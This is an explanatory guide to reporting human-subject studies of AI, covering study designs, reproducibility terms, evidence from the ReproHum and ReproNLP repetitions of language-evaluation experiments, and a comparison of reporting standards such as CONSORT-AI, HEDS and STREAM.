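# How to report a human-subject study of AI: participants, recruitment, conditions and analysis

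## What a report of a human study of AI must let readers do

A human-subject study of AI collects data from people who use an AI system, rate its output, or do the same task as the system for comparison. Such studies provide much of the evidence that AI assistants make their users better at their work or that programs outperform trained professionals. Most readers see only the written report, so they can check only as much of the work as the researchers described in it.

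### Four kinds of study

In a user study, people work with an AI system while researchers record what they do or what they think of it. Colley and colleagues, for example, measured how much people trusted a self-driving car with and without a visual explanation of what the car had recognised. The explanation raised trust in a simulated drive but not with footage from real roads. The example comes from *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), which surveys user studies of methods for showing people why a model gave the output it did.

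In a rating study, people judge a system's output, usually on a numerical scale. Nisioi and colleagues had three people rate the grammaticality of 70 outputs per system from 1 to 5. When Cooper and Shardlow repeated the evaluation, they used five raters and a scale from 1 to 10, which makes it a somewhat different measurement. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) lists both versions side by side.

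An uplift trial is a randomised trial of how access to AI changes people's performance. Researchers assign access at random, so any systematic difference between the groups should come from the AI and not from the kind of person who chooses to use it. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, and the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that AI might give people who want to cause harm. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, applies it to changes between versions of a model. The word also suggests an improvement, although a trial may well find no effect or a harmful one. Here "uplift trial" refers to the design, whatever the result.

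A human baseline is the score people reach on a task that an AI system also attempts. For example, RE-Bench, a 2024 evaluation, compares AI agents with human experts on AI research and development. Baselines are harder to interpret now that experts use AI in their ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues note that many thresholds for dangerous capabilities refer to expert-level performance without specifying whether the experts have AI help.

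### Conditions, and who sees which

In a hypothetical uplift trial, researchers test whether an AI assistant helps people solve problems. They randomise 150 people, 75 to work with the assistant and 75 without it, and give everyone 10 problems. They analyse 71 people who had the assistant and 69 who did not, so 10 of the people they randomised are missing from the analysis.

A condition is one of the situations that a study compares. This trial has two, working with the assistant and working without it. Each participant sees only one condition, so the design is between-subject. The researchers could instead have used a within-subject design, in which each participant sees several conditions and serves as their own comparison. All 150 people would then have solved five problems with the assistant and five without.

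Within-subject studies need fewer people, which helps when experts are scarce. Rong and colleagues cite one with 14 medical professionals, and one of their own with five radiologists. But earlier conditions can affect later ones. For example, people who have just solved five problems with help may learn a method and then use it when they work unaided. Researchers therefore put the conditions in random order, or rotate them so that each comes equally often in each position.

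Slightly more than 55% of the studies in the survey were between-subject, about 30% were within-subject, and the remaining 15% or so mixed the two. Dominguez and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, then showed everyone in the explanation group several types of explanation.

The choice between a within-subjects and a between-subjects design can change a study's result. In one study in the survey, explanations significantly affected how fair people thought a model was in the within-subjects comparison but not in the between-subjects one. The design also determines which statistical tests are valid, because scores from the same person are not independent.

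### Rerun the analysis, try another, repeat the study

A reader who doubts the result of the invented trial can check it in three ways. They can rerun the researchers' analysis on the 140 people's scores, which would expose a coding error or a mistyped number. They can analyse the same scores in another defensible way, perhaps adding whatever the 10 missing people completed, to see whether the conclusion depends on one choice. Or they can repeat the trial with new people, in case the first sample was unusual by chance.

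A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. The best evidence comes from SCORE, a large programme that tested published research in the social and behavioural sciences. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, reran the original analyses for 143 papers and rated 53.6% as precisely reproducible. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, collected new data on 274 claims, of which 151 replicated. In a third SCORE study, which Kelly and colleagues summarise, 74% of alternative analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. Kelly and colleagues describe the three outcomes as nearly uncorrelated, so apparently the same papers did not fail every time. None of this work was on AI, but human studies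 of AI borrow most of their methods from the same sciences, so the same is probably true of them.

Researchers do not agree on what to call these tests. In *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), Belz, Shimorina and colleagues noted a "bewildering range" of terms and compared definitions from six contexts, finding no two compatible. According to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), some research communities use "reproduce" for obtaining a result again with the original data and code and "replicate" for obtaining it with new data, while others use the two words the other way round.

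ACM, the main professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it announced that it had swapped the definitions of "Results Reproduced" and "Results Replicated". It left the older badges as they were, so the meaning of a badge depends on whether ACM issued it before or after the middle of May 2020. The Center for Open Science acknowledges in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication.

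"Repeatable" is used even less consistently. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, it means that researchers can reliably repeat their own results. In metrology, the science of measurement, it describes how closely measurements agree when repeated under the same conditions. The Center for Open Science now uses it as an umbrella term for all three tests. Belz and colleagues (2023) call an experiment repeatable if others can run it again with an identical design. They call an evaluation reproducible if it gives the same results each time people run it, which is closer to what the Center calls replicability.

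The usage from here on follows the Center for Open Science for the three tests, avoids "repeatable", and adds one word:

- A result is *reproducible* if the same analysis of the same data gives it again.
- A conclusion is *robust* if other reasonable analyses of the same data support it.
- A finding is *replicable* if the same question put to new participants gives a consistent answer.
- A study is *rerunnable* if the researchers have described it fully enough for others to carry it out again.

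The National Academies count results as consistent if they agree within the uncertainty of the thing under study. The results need not be identical, since another 150 people would not solve exactly as many problems as the first 150.

A study is rerunnable if its report describes the method well enough for another team to repeat it, and replicable if repeating it gives the same result. When a second team gets a different result, readers can learn something about the finding if the study was rerunnable, but if the original description was too thin to follow, they can't tell whether the finding was wrong or the second team did something different. Belz and colleagues estimated in 2023 that only about 5% of human evaluations in language technology are rerunnable from public information.

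### What to put in the report

Rong and colleagues searched five years of papers from nine conferences on AI and human-computer interaction and selected the 97 that tested explainable models on people. They used these papers to write a guideline for running such studies, which ends with a short list of what to report. Each item on the list helps with at least one of the three tests.

| What to report | Test it serves | What a reader of the invented trial can do with it |
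|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Reproducibility, robustness, replicability | Check that the data hold 71 and 69 people, ask what happens if the missing 10 go back in, and decide how many people to recruit for a new trial |
| Characteristics of participants | Robustness, replicability | See whether the gap remains after allowing for skill, and look for similar people |
| Recruitment | Replicability | Recruit in the same way |
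| Exact conditions | Replicability | Give new people the same problems, instructions and time |
| Model and hyperparameters (the settings that its developers chose) | Replicability | Set up the same assistant |
| Name and parameters of each test | Reproducibility, robustness | Run the same test on the scores, or pick a reasonable alternative to it |
| Aggregated measurements and their statistical validity | Reproducibility, replicability | Compare the published averages with recomputed ones, and later with those from new people |

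The survey's text goes a little further than its list. Researchers should also give the number of people in each condition, how they obtained consent, what incentives they offered, and how they checked the assumptions behind their tests. They should name the exact variant of a test, for example "a two-way ANOVA with the independent variables X and Y" and not just "ANOVA". (ANOVA, or analysis of variance, is a standard way to compare averages across conditions.)

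Most of the list helps people who want to repeat the study. It is less useful to readers who want to reanalyze the existing data, because it has no entry for the data themselves. Knowing the name of the test is not much use without the 140 scores to run it on. Rong and colleagues also mark the model and its hyperparameters as something to report "for reproducibility". Here the word must mean something like being able to repeat the study with new people, because rerunning the statistics on saved scores doesn't require the model.

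Rong and colleagues also did not measure whether studies that follow their list are easier to check. They based its advice on what they judged good practice in the papers they read. The list is shorter than the formal reporting standards that other groups have published, but it is a fair minimum.

### A careless report

Suppose the researchers in the invented trial write it up like this:

> We asked 140 participants to solve problems with or without an AI assistant. Participants who had the assistant solved significantly more problems (p < 0.05).

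Every word of it could be true. The p-value means that, if the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time. But here is what a reader cannot find out:

- How many people started. The 10 who disappeared are invisible, and so is the split between the conditions, four from the assistant condition and six from the other. Had most of them been weak solvers who gave up when they had no help, their absence would make the unaided group look better than it was.
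- Whether each person saw one condition or both. "With or without" fits either design.
- Who the participants were, where the researchers found them, and whether they had used an AI assistant before. A result from first-year students may not hold for engineers.
- What the problems were, how many each person got, how long they had, and who decided that an answer was correct.
- Which assistant it was, in which version and with which settings, and whether the provider updated it halfway through.
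- Whether the people without the assistant really worked without AI. Kelly and colleagues list unsanctioned use of AI in the comparison group among the main threats to such trials, and a participant at home needs only a second browser tab.
- How large the gap was. "Significantly more" could mean three extra problems out of 10, or a third of one.
- Which test produced the p-value, and on what. The trial has 140 people but 1,400 answers, and a test that treats every answer as an independent observation will usually make the evidence look stronger than it is.
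- Whether the researchers planned this comparison beforehand, or tried several and published the one that worked.
- Where the scores are.

The last gap alone rules out rerunning the analysis or trying a different one. Someone could still recruit 150 new people, give them all some problems and give half of them some assistant. If the assistant made no difference, the original researchers could reply that it was the wrong assistant or that the problems were too easy, and their two sentences would not include enough detail to refute them.

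## What published studies leave out, and what happened when they were repeated

The two-sentence report above is invented, but real reports in language technology are often not much easier to work from. The 5% estimate for rerunnable evaluations came from Belz and colleagues' search for experiments to repeat in their ReproHum project, before its laboratories could start work. In the project, some 20 laboratories repeat published human evaluations to learn which kinds give stable results.

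### From 177 papers to 15

In July 2022 the team searched for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants" in papers published from 2018 to 2022 at ACL, the main conference in language technology, and in its journal TACL. The search returned 177 papers. After reading them, the team dropped 61 and kept 116. Most of the 61 did not report a new human evaluation. Six would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to evaluators to repeat, and nine either followed people over a long period or relied on specialists such as doctors.

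In a companion paper, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report what they could learn about the experiments in 116 papers. They could not tell what kind of people had taken part for 37 of the papers, or how many people had taken part for 59. They judged that fewer than 5% of the papers gave enough public information for another team to repeat the experiment.

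The researchers wrote to each paper's authors up to three times, asking for the texts that participants had judged, the form they had filled in, the number and type of participants, and the cost. They received replies about 45 papers and none about the other 71. Authors supplied enough information to continue for 20 of the 45 papers, could not supply the texts or the form for 16, and stopped answering for eight. The remaining experiment was too different from the others. Authors who replied but could not help had usually left a graduate position and not kept the files. Some in companies could not share them for business reasons.

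The 20 papers contained 28 experiments. The team had to ask further questions about 26 of them, often several times, and eventually got every detail on their list for 20 experiments from 15 papers.

These steps explain why the two papers on this work give different figures for what author help achieves:

- 17% is 20 papers out of 115 (the 116 minus the experiment that was too unlike the rest). It counts authors who sent the basic materials.
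- "About 20%" is apparently the same figure, rounded up for the summary.
- 13% comes from the companion paper, which does not show the division. It matches 15 papers out of 116, the ones with no detail still missing.

Reiter (2024), a member of the team, reports in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* that none of the papers they considered had enough information. The difference between none and 5% probably depends on how much detail one requires. Authors who did not reply may have kept perfect records, so the share of experiments that could in principle be recovered may be higher than the 13% that a determined team recovered.

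### A random check

The first 20 papers were not a fair sample because they came from authors who answered their email, so Belz and colleagues drew another 20 at random from 631 papers, this time including EMNLP, a second large conference, and used only what was public. These 20 papers reported 26 experiments. Only one of the papers had made both the judged texts and the form available. From this sample alone, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, but the result agrees with the estimate from the 116.

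The table sets these 26 experiments beside the 28 whose authors had helped.

| Detail | Clear from public information (26 experiments) | Clear after authors helped (28 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of participant | 14 | 26 |
| Total number of participants | 14 | 23 |
| Total number of items judged | 22 | 26 |
| Items judged by each participant | 13 | 24 |
| Definitions of what to judge | 5 | 25 |
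| Instructions, beyond the most basic | 3 | 23 |
| Practice task | 2 | 24 |
| Training session | 1 | 24 |

"Clear" here means that the team could tell, for instance, whether or not participants had received training. If a paper doesn't mention training, a reader who assumes there was none is probably right, since 24 of the 28 experiments with author help had none and the other four stayed unclear. The same assumption is less safe for instructions. Eight experiments had given participants proper instructions, 15 had not, and five stayed unclear, so someone repeating one of them from the paper alone would often have set it up wrongly.

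### Papers from 2024 and 2025

All of that describes papers up to 2022. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts such as summaries, dialogues and stories. They checked each paper for 20 items and counted an item as reported if the paper gave any information about it. Not every item applies to every study, but they expected most studies to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven.

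Most papers gave the number of texts judged (85%) and the number of people judging (77%). About half included the guidelines given to the judges. Only 35% mentioned a recruitment platform, 29% payment and 11% ethics review. A standard error, confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty appeared in 9%. No paper set its sample size with a power analysis, which calculates how many observations a study needs.

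Only about half of the 116 older papers made the number of participants clear, but the higher rate that Mei and colleagues found may not mean that reporting has improved, because they marked more leniently and looked at a different mix of studies. When they had a language model label a larger set of 1,891 papers, reporting rates were much the same from 2023 to 2025. They also found no better reporting in papers that used human ratings to check whether a language model can replace human raters, where an undocumented human rating undermines the model's score as well.

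*Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a study of reporting by Mei and colleagues, gives inconsistent figures for the same annotation exercise. Its methods section gives 81% agreement between annotators on yes-or-no items, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.51. The sample paragraph it offers as a template for other researchers gives 73% and 0.54.

### Mistakes in the well-documented experiments

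ReproHum chose six of the experiments with complete details to repeat first. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports that each of the six contained a mistake. Some of the mistakes were in code. In one experiment, people marked factual errors in texts, but the analysis script stored only the last error in each sentence, so a sentence with three errors counted as having one. In another, the public setup script loaded the second system's texts twice and never loaded the third system's. The original researchers said they introduced this mistake after the experiment, while tidying their code for release. If so, it did not affect their results, but anyone who followed the published materials would have run a different experiment.

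Other mistakes involved how people entered their answers and which answers the researchers kept. One form asked people to rate every sentence of a text by typing a list of numbers separated by commas, and some typed two numbers for three sentences. In one experiment the researchers kept only the ratings of the person they considered most experienced. In another they excluded people whose answers looked too far off, but recorded no rule for what counted as too far.

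Such a choice can make a result look better than it is, as a seventh experiment shows. Four people rated each sentence, and the original researchers discarded any rating more than one median absolute deviation (the typical distance of the ratings from their median) from the median. The usual cut-off is three, which would have removed nothing in the example that Thomson and colleagues work through. Discarding the ratings that differed most raised the reported agreement. Thomson and colleagues noticed only because they could not reproduce the published figures from the raw ratings.

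Some papers also contained plain reporting errors. One gave 50 items for each of two settings when each had 25, and another gave one percentage in the text and a different one in a figure. A careful reader might catch the mismatched percentage, but finding the others requires the data, the code or the form.

These researchers were among the few who shared their files, so they were not necessarily sloppier than others. Thomson and colleagues cite a check by Carlisle of medical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, which found flaws in 44% of the trials that came with data on individual patients and in 2% of those that did not. Much of that difference is surely because flaws are harder to find without the data.

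The team had planned to copy each original experiment exactly. Because that would have meant copying its mistakes, they decided instead to correct and standardise each design, have two laboratories run it, and compare the two new results with each other.

### How to measure whether a repetition agrees

When new people rate the same texts, their average will almost never equal the old one to the second decimal. The question is how far apart two averages may lie. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, borrowed an answer from metrology, where researchers describe the spread of repeated measurements with the coefficient of variation: the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. With only two or three scores this tends to come out too low, so Belz uses a corrected version, CV*:

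CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × (s* / |m|) × 100

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean, and s* is their standard deviation after a correction for small samples. A CV* of 0 means the scores are identical. Other fields have since adopted the measure. For example, *RecourseBench*, a 2026 benchmark for methods that tell people how they could change an automated decision, uses it to compare published results with reruns of the code.

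Take a case from 2025. Five people rated how readable a system's questions and answers about children's stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.71. Five new people gave the same material 3.85. CV* takes five steps:

1. Shift the scale so that it starts at 0, which turns the scores into 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Take the mean, 3.28.
3. Take the standard deviation, 0.608, and divide it by 0.798, the correction for two scores. This gives 0.762.
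4. Divide by the mean: 0.762 / 3.28 = 23.24%.
5. Multiply by 1 + 1/8, the small-sample factor for two scores. The result is 26.14.

The first step shifts the scale because a percentage of the mean depends on where zero is. Without the shift, the same two scores would give about 20, and a study would look less reproducible just because it numbered its scale from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5.

For two scores, CV* is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean (0.86 / 3.28 = 26.2%). Belz warns that CV* is less reliable when calculated from two scores than from three or more.

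A value of 26 is medium by the bands in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). For a human evaluation, anything up to about 10 is good, 10 to about 30 is medium, and more than that is poor. The bands come from earlier repetitions, so they show how a result compares with what is usual in the field, but they don't show how much variation would overturn a particular conclusion.

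The readability study had three sets of questions and answers to compare:

| Source of the questions and answers | Original average | Repeated average | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| The new system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| An older system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |

The new raters scored everything lower but ranked the three in the same order, so rank agreement was perfect while CV* was only medium. The claim that the new system beats the older one held up, since it depends more on the order than on CV*. Comparing 4.71 with a score from another paper is unsafe, because CV* matters more there.

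Neither measure covers everything a reader might care about. In the repetition, the new system's lead over the older one changed little, from 0.63 to 0.71 points, but its distance from the reference set more than doubled, from 0.24 to 0.53. A claim that the system had nearly reached the quality of the reference set would look much weaker after the repetition, even though the rank agreement was perfect. Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a perfect match has a one-in-six chance of happening by luck.

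### The repetitions

Belz and colleagues collected the first repetitions, from three rounds between 2020 and 2022, and none reproduced the original order of all the systems on every criterion. When Cooper and Shardlow repeated the grammaticality ratings by Nisioi and colleagues, with more raters and a longer scale, the systems came out in reverse order. The average CV*, which measures how much results vary between the original study and its repetition, ranged from about 9 to 72 across studies.

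ReproNLP, the later series of rounds, was better organised. The organisers gave each laboratory the original materials. Before starting, each laboratory filled in HEDS, a form for recording every detail of a human evaluation. In 2025 laboratories submitted eight repetitions of six experiments. Each experiment covered one question about one set of texts. "Same order" in the table is the number of pairs of systems that the new raters ranked the same way as the original raters.

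| What people judged | Raters, original | Raters, repetition | Mean CV* against the original | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries in another language are | 7 | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase is closest in meaning, first laboratory | unknown | 120 | 4.81 | 6 of 6 |
| The same, second laboratory | unknown | 120 | 5.05 | 6 of 6 |
| Which summary is better overall, first laboratory | 4 | 4 | 43.46 | 1 of 1 |
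| The same, second laboratory | 4 | 4 | 23.25 | 0 of 1 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | 6 | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Whether a scientific definition contains errors | 2 | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

For all these experiments, the original authors had agreed to the repetition and supplied what Belz and colleagues call "very detailed information". Where something was still unclear, the laboratories and the project team agreed on a solution, and both laboratories repeating that experiment used it. So the worst results can't be due to laboratories guessing at details missing from a paper. Mean CV* still ranged from 1.08 to 58.71, and half of the eight repetitions both kept every system in its original order and had a CV* under 30.

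Two laboratories repeated the summary experiment, in which raters saw pairs of summaries and ranked the better one 1 and the other 2. In the original, the newly proposed system beat its rival with an average rank of 1.38 against 1.57. It won narrowly in the first laboratory, with 1.27 against 1.33, and lost in the second, with 1.49 against 1.46. Both laboratories used the same materials and the same number of raters, so the likely explanation is that the two systems' summaries are about equally good and that four raters are too few to tell which is better. Full reporting made the repetitions possible and lets readers work out why the results disagree, but results from so few raters can still vary.

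This case also shows two weaknesses in CV*. By this measure, the second laboratory, which reversed the result, came closer to the original than the first, which confirmed it. CV* also depends on which end of the scale counts as zero. The new system's three average ranks give a CV* of 35.39. If the raters had given 2 points to the better summary and 1 to the other, the same choices would give 21.69, which moves the system from poor to medium.

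Where human results conflicted, Belz and colleagues used language models to repeat the rating task. For the summaries, the models' ratings agreed with the results from the original study and the first laboratory. This is weak evidence of what human readers prefer, because several models' ratings may share a bias that readers do not have.

The 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds cover 26 sets of ratings. By the organisers' bands, eight are good, 13 medium and five poor. Studies with more raters did better, and 13 of the 14 with at least seven raters had a CV* below 23. Comparing texts with each other gave steadier results than scoring them one at a time (mean CV* of 16.35 against 23.06). The two worst results by far came from asking people to count things in a text. The studies differ in many ways, so these patterns may suggest causes but don't prove them.

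The organisers called the 2025 round "likely the last edition", and no 2026 round seems to have followed. The BlackboxNLP workshop has a reproducibility challenge in 2026, in which teams test baselines and check whether findings extend to other data, but it does not involve recruiting new raters.

### Beyond language technology

Nearly all the repeated studies are rating studies. Of the 28 experiments whose authors helped, 26 asked people for a subjective opinion of a text. The searches also excluded long-running studies, studies with specialists and studies that cost more than $2,000, which rules out many uplift trials and most human baselines with experts. The invented trial would probably have been too expensive, because paying 150 people $15 each already costs $2,250.

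Uplift trials probably have similar omissions. Any human study, not just one about language, can lose track of how many people took part, who they were and what they were told, for example when a student leaves or nobody keeps the files. Mistakes in scripts and exclusions after the fact can also happen in any field. But the 5% figure comes from one field and one period, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure for uplift trials.

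The CV* values carry over least to an uplift trial, because much of the variation in ratings comes from people being stricter or milder, as in the readability study. That variation mostly disappears when researchers count correct answers to a fixed set of problems. But a rating study is easier to repeat in one respect, because the system's texts are saved in a file and a laboratory can show the same file to new people years later. In the invented trial, people work with a live assistant. By the time somebody repeats it, the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model, and the new participants may have had another year's practice with AI. The two trials could then get different results that are both correct.

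Rank agreement is also a weak test for a trial like this one, which has only two conditions. If the assistant made no difference, a repetition would still favour the same group about half the time. To judge a repetition, readers need the size of the gap between the groups in both trials and the uncertainty around each gap.

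## Which reporting standard to follow, and whether standards improve reports

In most of those studies, the researchers once knew the missing details but did not write them down. A reporting standard reminds authors to include such details. It is an agreed list, usually a checklist, of what a study report must state. Medical researchers have had one for randomised trials since 1996, and researchers running a human study of AI can now choose among at least nine. One has only five questions about participants, another has 106 items, and each suits some kinds of study better than others.

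### Standards for trials

Medicine's standard is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which its developers revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 Statement*, by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, describes the latest revision. The developers first collected published comments on the 2010 version and research on how poor reporting misleads readers. They used these to list possible changes, which experts rated over several rounds in a Delphi survey. The first round had 317 participants, 198 of them statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists. Thirty experts then discussed the results at a two-day meeting.

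The 2025 version has 30 items and a diagram that shows how many people took part at each stage of the trial. It covers only reporting, so a badly designed trial can satisfy every item if its authors describe it honestly. It concentrates on between-subject trials with two groups. Hopewell and colleagues list 19 of the extensions for other designs and topics, including one for crossover trials (the medical name for within-subject trials) and one for social and psychological interventions.

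*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, the extension for medical AI, which adds 14 items, for example on which version of the algorithm the researchers used. CONSORT-AI was drafted before chatbots became common in medicine, as Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. It has no item for the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot), for settings such as how much randomness the model uses, or for how users accessed the model.

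DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, when a few clinicians first use an AI system with real patients, before any large trial. Vasey and colleagues published it in 2022, with 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones.

Kelly and colleagues published 33 guidelines in 2026 for randomised trials of access to AI in any field. Eight researchers adapted them from practice in software engineering, economics, health and psychology, and grouped them under five principles: whether the outcome measures the skill that matters, whether the AI caused the difference, to whom the result applies, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check the work. Each guideline comes with practical steps and a reason. Many of them concern design, so they are more useful before a trial than after it. Researchers who follow them still need CONSORT, because the guidelines include publishing a completed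 CONSORT-AI checklist (or its counterpart for trial protocols) and a CONSORT-style diagram of participants.

Kelly and colleagues say they have not validated the guidelines. The research community has not systematically reviewed them, and nobody has piloted them or measured whether trials that follow them are better.

### Standards for ratings, robots and baselines

HEDS, the form that laboratories filled in before the ReproNLP repetitions, is for studies in which people judge a language system's output. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents the current version, which has 62 questions. Researchers answer 21 of them again for each additional quality they measure, so a study of fluency alone needs 62 answers and a study of four qualities needs 125.

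HEDS is long but has gaps. It has questions on the kind of input and output a system handles but none on the system's version or settings. Researchers answering its question on the number of evaluators must not count people they later excluded. In the invented trial, they would report 140, and readers would not learn about the other 10 unless the researchers mentioned them under quality checks.

User studies with robots have their own standard, RUSH (Reporting User Studies in Human-Robot Interaction). According to *The RUSH Checklist* (2026), nine specialists drew up 116 candidate items from the literature and 34 experts rated them in two rounds. The list kept the 106 items that at least 70% of the experts supported, some of which apply only in certain contexts. The experts rejected few items, which is unsurprising because almost any detail matters to some study, and experts who consider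 one item at a time have little reason to reject it.

Reporting in the field did need improvement. *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?* (2022) examined papers on human-robot interaction from 2019 to 2021 and judged that too few reported recruitment, pay and gender. In *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, who drafted a shorter form for an IEEE standards group, cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found 121 relevant papers but could use only 26.

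Human baselines are also poorly documented. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. The nearest thing to a standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written for AI companies that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Outside experts, 23 in all, commented on the draft. Three of its 28 criteria concern human baselines: who the people were and how the researchers recruited them; what they scored and how their test differed from the model's; and how the researchers drew out their performance. None of the three is specific to weapons, so they would serve for other baselines too. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM is not sufficient for uplift trials.

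Authors at the main language-technology conferences must also complete the Responsible NLP checklist. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, trace it to several earlier checklists on reproducibility and the use of data. Five of the checklist's 23 questions are about participants: their instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval and demographics. The checklist has no question about the number of participants.

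The American Psychological Association's Journal Article Reporting Standards (JARS) have a general list and separate modules for different designs, including experiments without random assignment, so the number of items depends on the study.

| Standard | Kind of study | Size | How its developers made it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 | Randomised trials, mainly with two groups | 30 items and a diagram | Literature review, survey of 317 people, meeting of 30 experts | Anything specific to AI |
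| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of medical AI | 14 items on top of CONSORT | Expert consensus | System prompt, model settings, means of access |
| DECIDE-AI | Early clinical use of AI | 27 items | Expert consensus | Studies outside medicine |
| 33 guidelines of 2026 | Randomised trials of access to AI | 33 guidelines | Eight researchers adapted other fields' standards | Evidence that following them helps |
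| HEDS 3.0 | Ratings of language systems | 62 questions, plus 21 for each further quality | Its developers revised earlier versions after using them | System version, assignment to conditions, a count of excluded raters |
| RUSH | User studies with robots | 106 items | Nine specialists drafted, 34 experts rated | Studies without robots |
| STREAM | Tests of chemical and biological risk | 28 criteria, three on human baselines | Lead authors drafted, 23 experts commented | Much of what an uplift trial needs |
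| Responsible NLP checklist | All papers at certain conferences | 23 questions, five on participants | Conference organisers built on earlier checklists | Number of participants, conditions |
| JARS | Psychology studies of most designs | Depends on the design | Expert groups at the American Psychological Association | Details of an AI system |

### How to choose

The best guide is what the participants did:

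- If researchers assigned people at random to work with or without AI, they should follow CONSORT 2025, add the extension for their design or subject, and take from CONSORT-AI whatever fits.
- If people rated a system's output, the researchers should fill in HEDS.
- If people interacted with a robot, they should use RUSH.
- If the report sets human scores beside an AI system's, it should meet STREAM's three baseline criteria.
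- For anything else JARS is the sensible default, or DECIDE-AI if clinicians were trying out a system with patients.

A study that did two of these things should use both lists, each for the part it covers. If a journal or conference has its own form, authors should fill that in too, but it does not replace the lists. For example, someone could answer "yes" to every participant question in the Responsible NLP checklist without saying how many people took part.

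The researchers in the invented trial randomised people to two groups, the design that CONSORT 2025 addresses. Solving problems with an assistant is not a medical treatment, so they should also use the CONSORT extension for social and psychological interventions. The extension dates from 2018, before the latest revision, but Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to keep using the existing extensions until their developers update them.

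The researchers should then go through CONSORT-AI. The item on the version of the system clearly applies. The item on poor-quality input data makes little sense when participants type their own questions, and a sentence saying so is enough. CONSORT-AI doesn't require the system prompt or the model's settings, so the researchers would have to add those themselves. CONSORT and CONSORT-AI together have 44 items, not counting the 2018 extension.

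That would fix most of the careless two-sentence report, and the diagram would show readers how many people each group lost. CONSORT is less help with people in the comparison group who secretly use a chatbot. The nearest item concerns any other care that patients received during the trial, and using a chatbot in another browser tab doesn't obviously count as care. Kelly and colleagues cover this kind of contamination directly, so the researchers should read the 33 guidelines while they are still planning.

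HEDS would matter only if judges had rated the solutions. If the researchers had chosen a within-subject design, they would have needed the crossover extension. If they also used the unaided group's score as a baseline for the assistant working alone, they should check STREAM's three criteria.

### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has the longest record with reporting standards, and it suggests that they help somewhat. A review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Authors in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than authors in other journals. Hopewell and colleagues, who cite the review, say it can't prove cause and effect. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. Hopewell and colleagues also concede that authors may be covering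 more items without giving readers much more information.

Comparisons over time show a similar, modest gain. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* cites a review of 356 surgical trial abstracts, which covered an average of 6.1 of 15 items before CONSORT and 8.1 after it. Many other things will have changed in surgery over the same years, so the gain may not all be due to CONSORT. Even after CONSORT, fewer than half of the abstracts gave basic details such as the number of people analysed.

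Most studies of adherence to CONSORT-AI measure it at a single point in time, and their results differ. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found a median agreement of 90% with the checklist across 65 trials. A review of AI trials in primary care found that 65% of the applicable items were reported adequately. Ko and colleagues reviewed 74 reports of trials with generative AI, nearly all of them on language models, and found that adherence ranged from 0% to 98.6% depending on the item. The reports nearly always gave the general facts and described what the system produced. Only 17 fully met the item on the system's version, and none of the 72 reports to which the item on poor-quality input applied met it.

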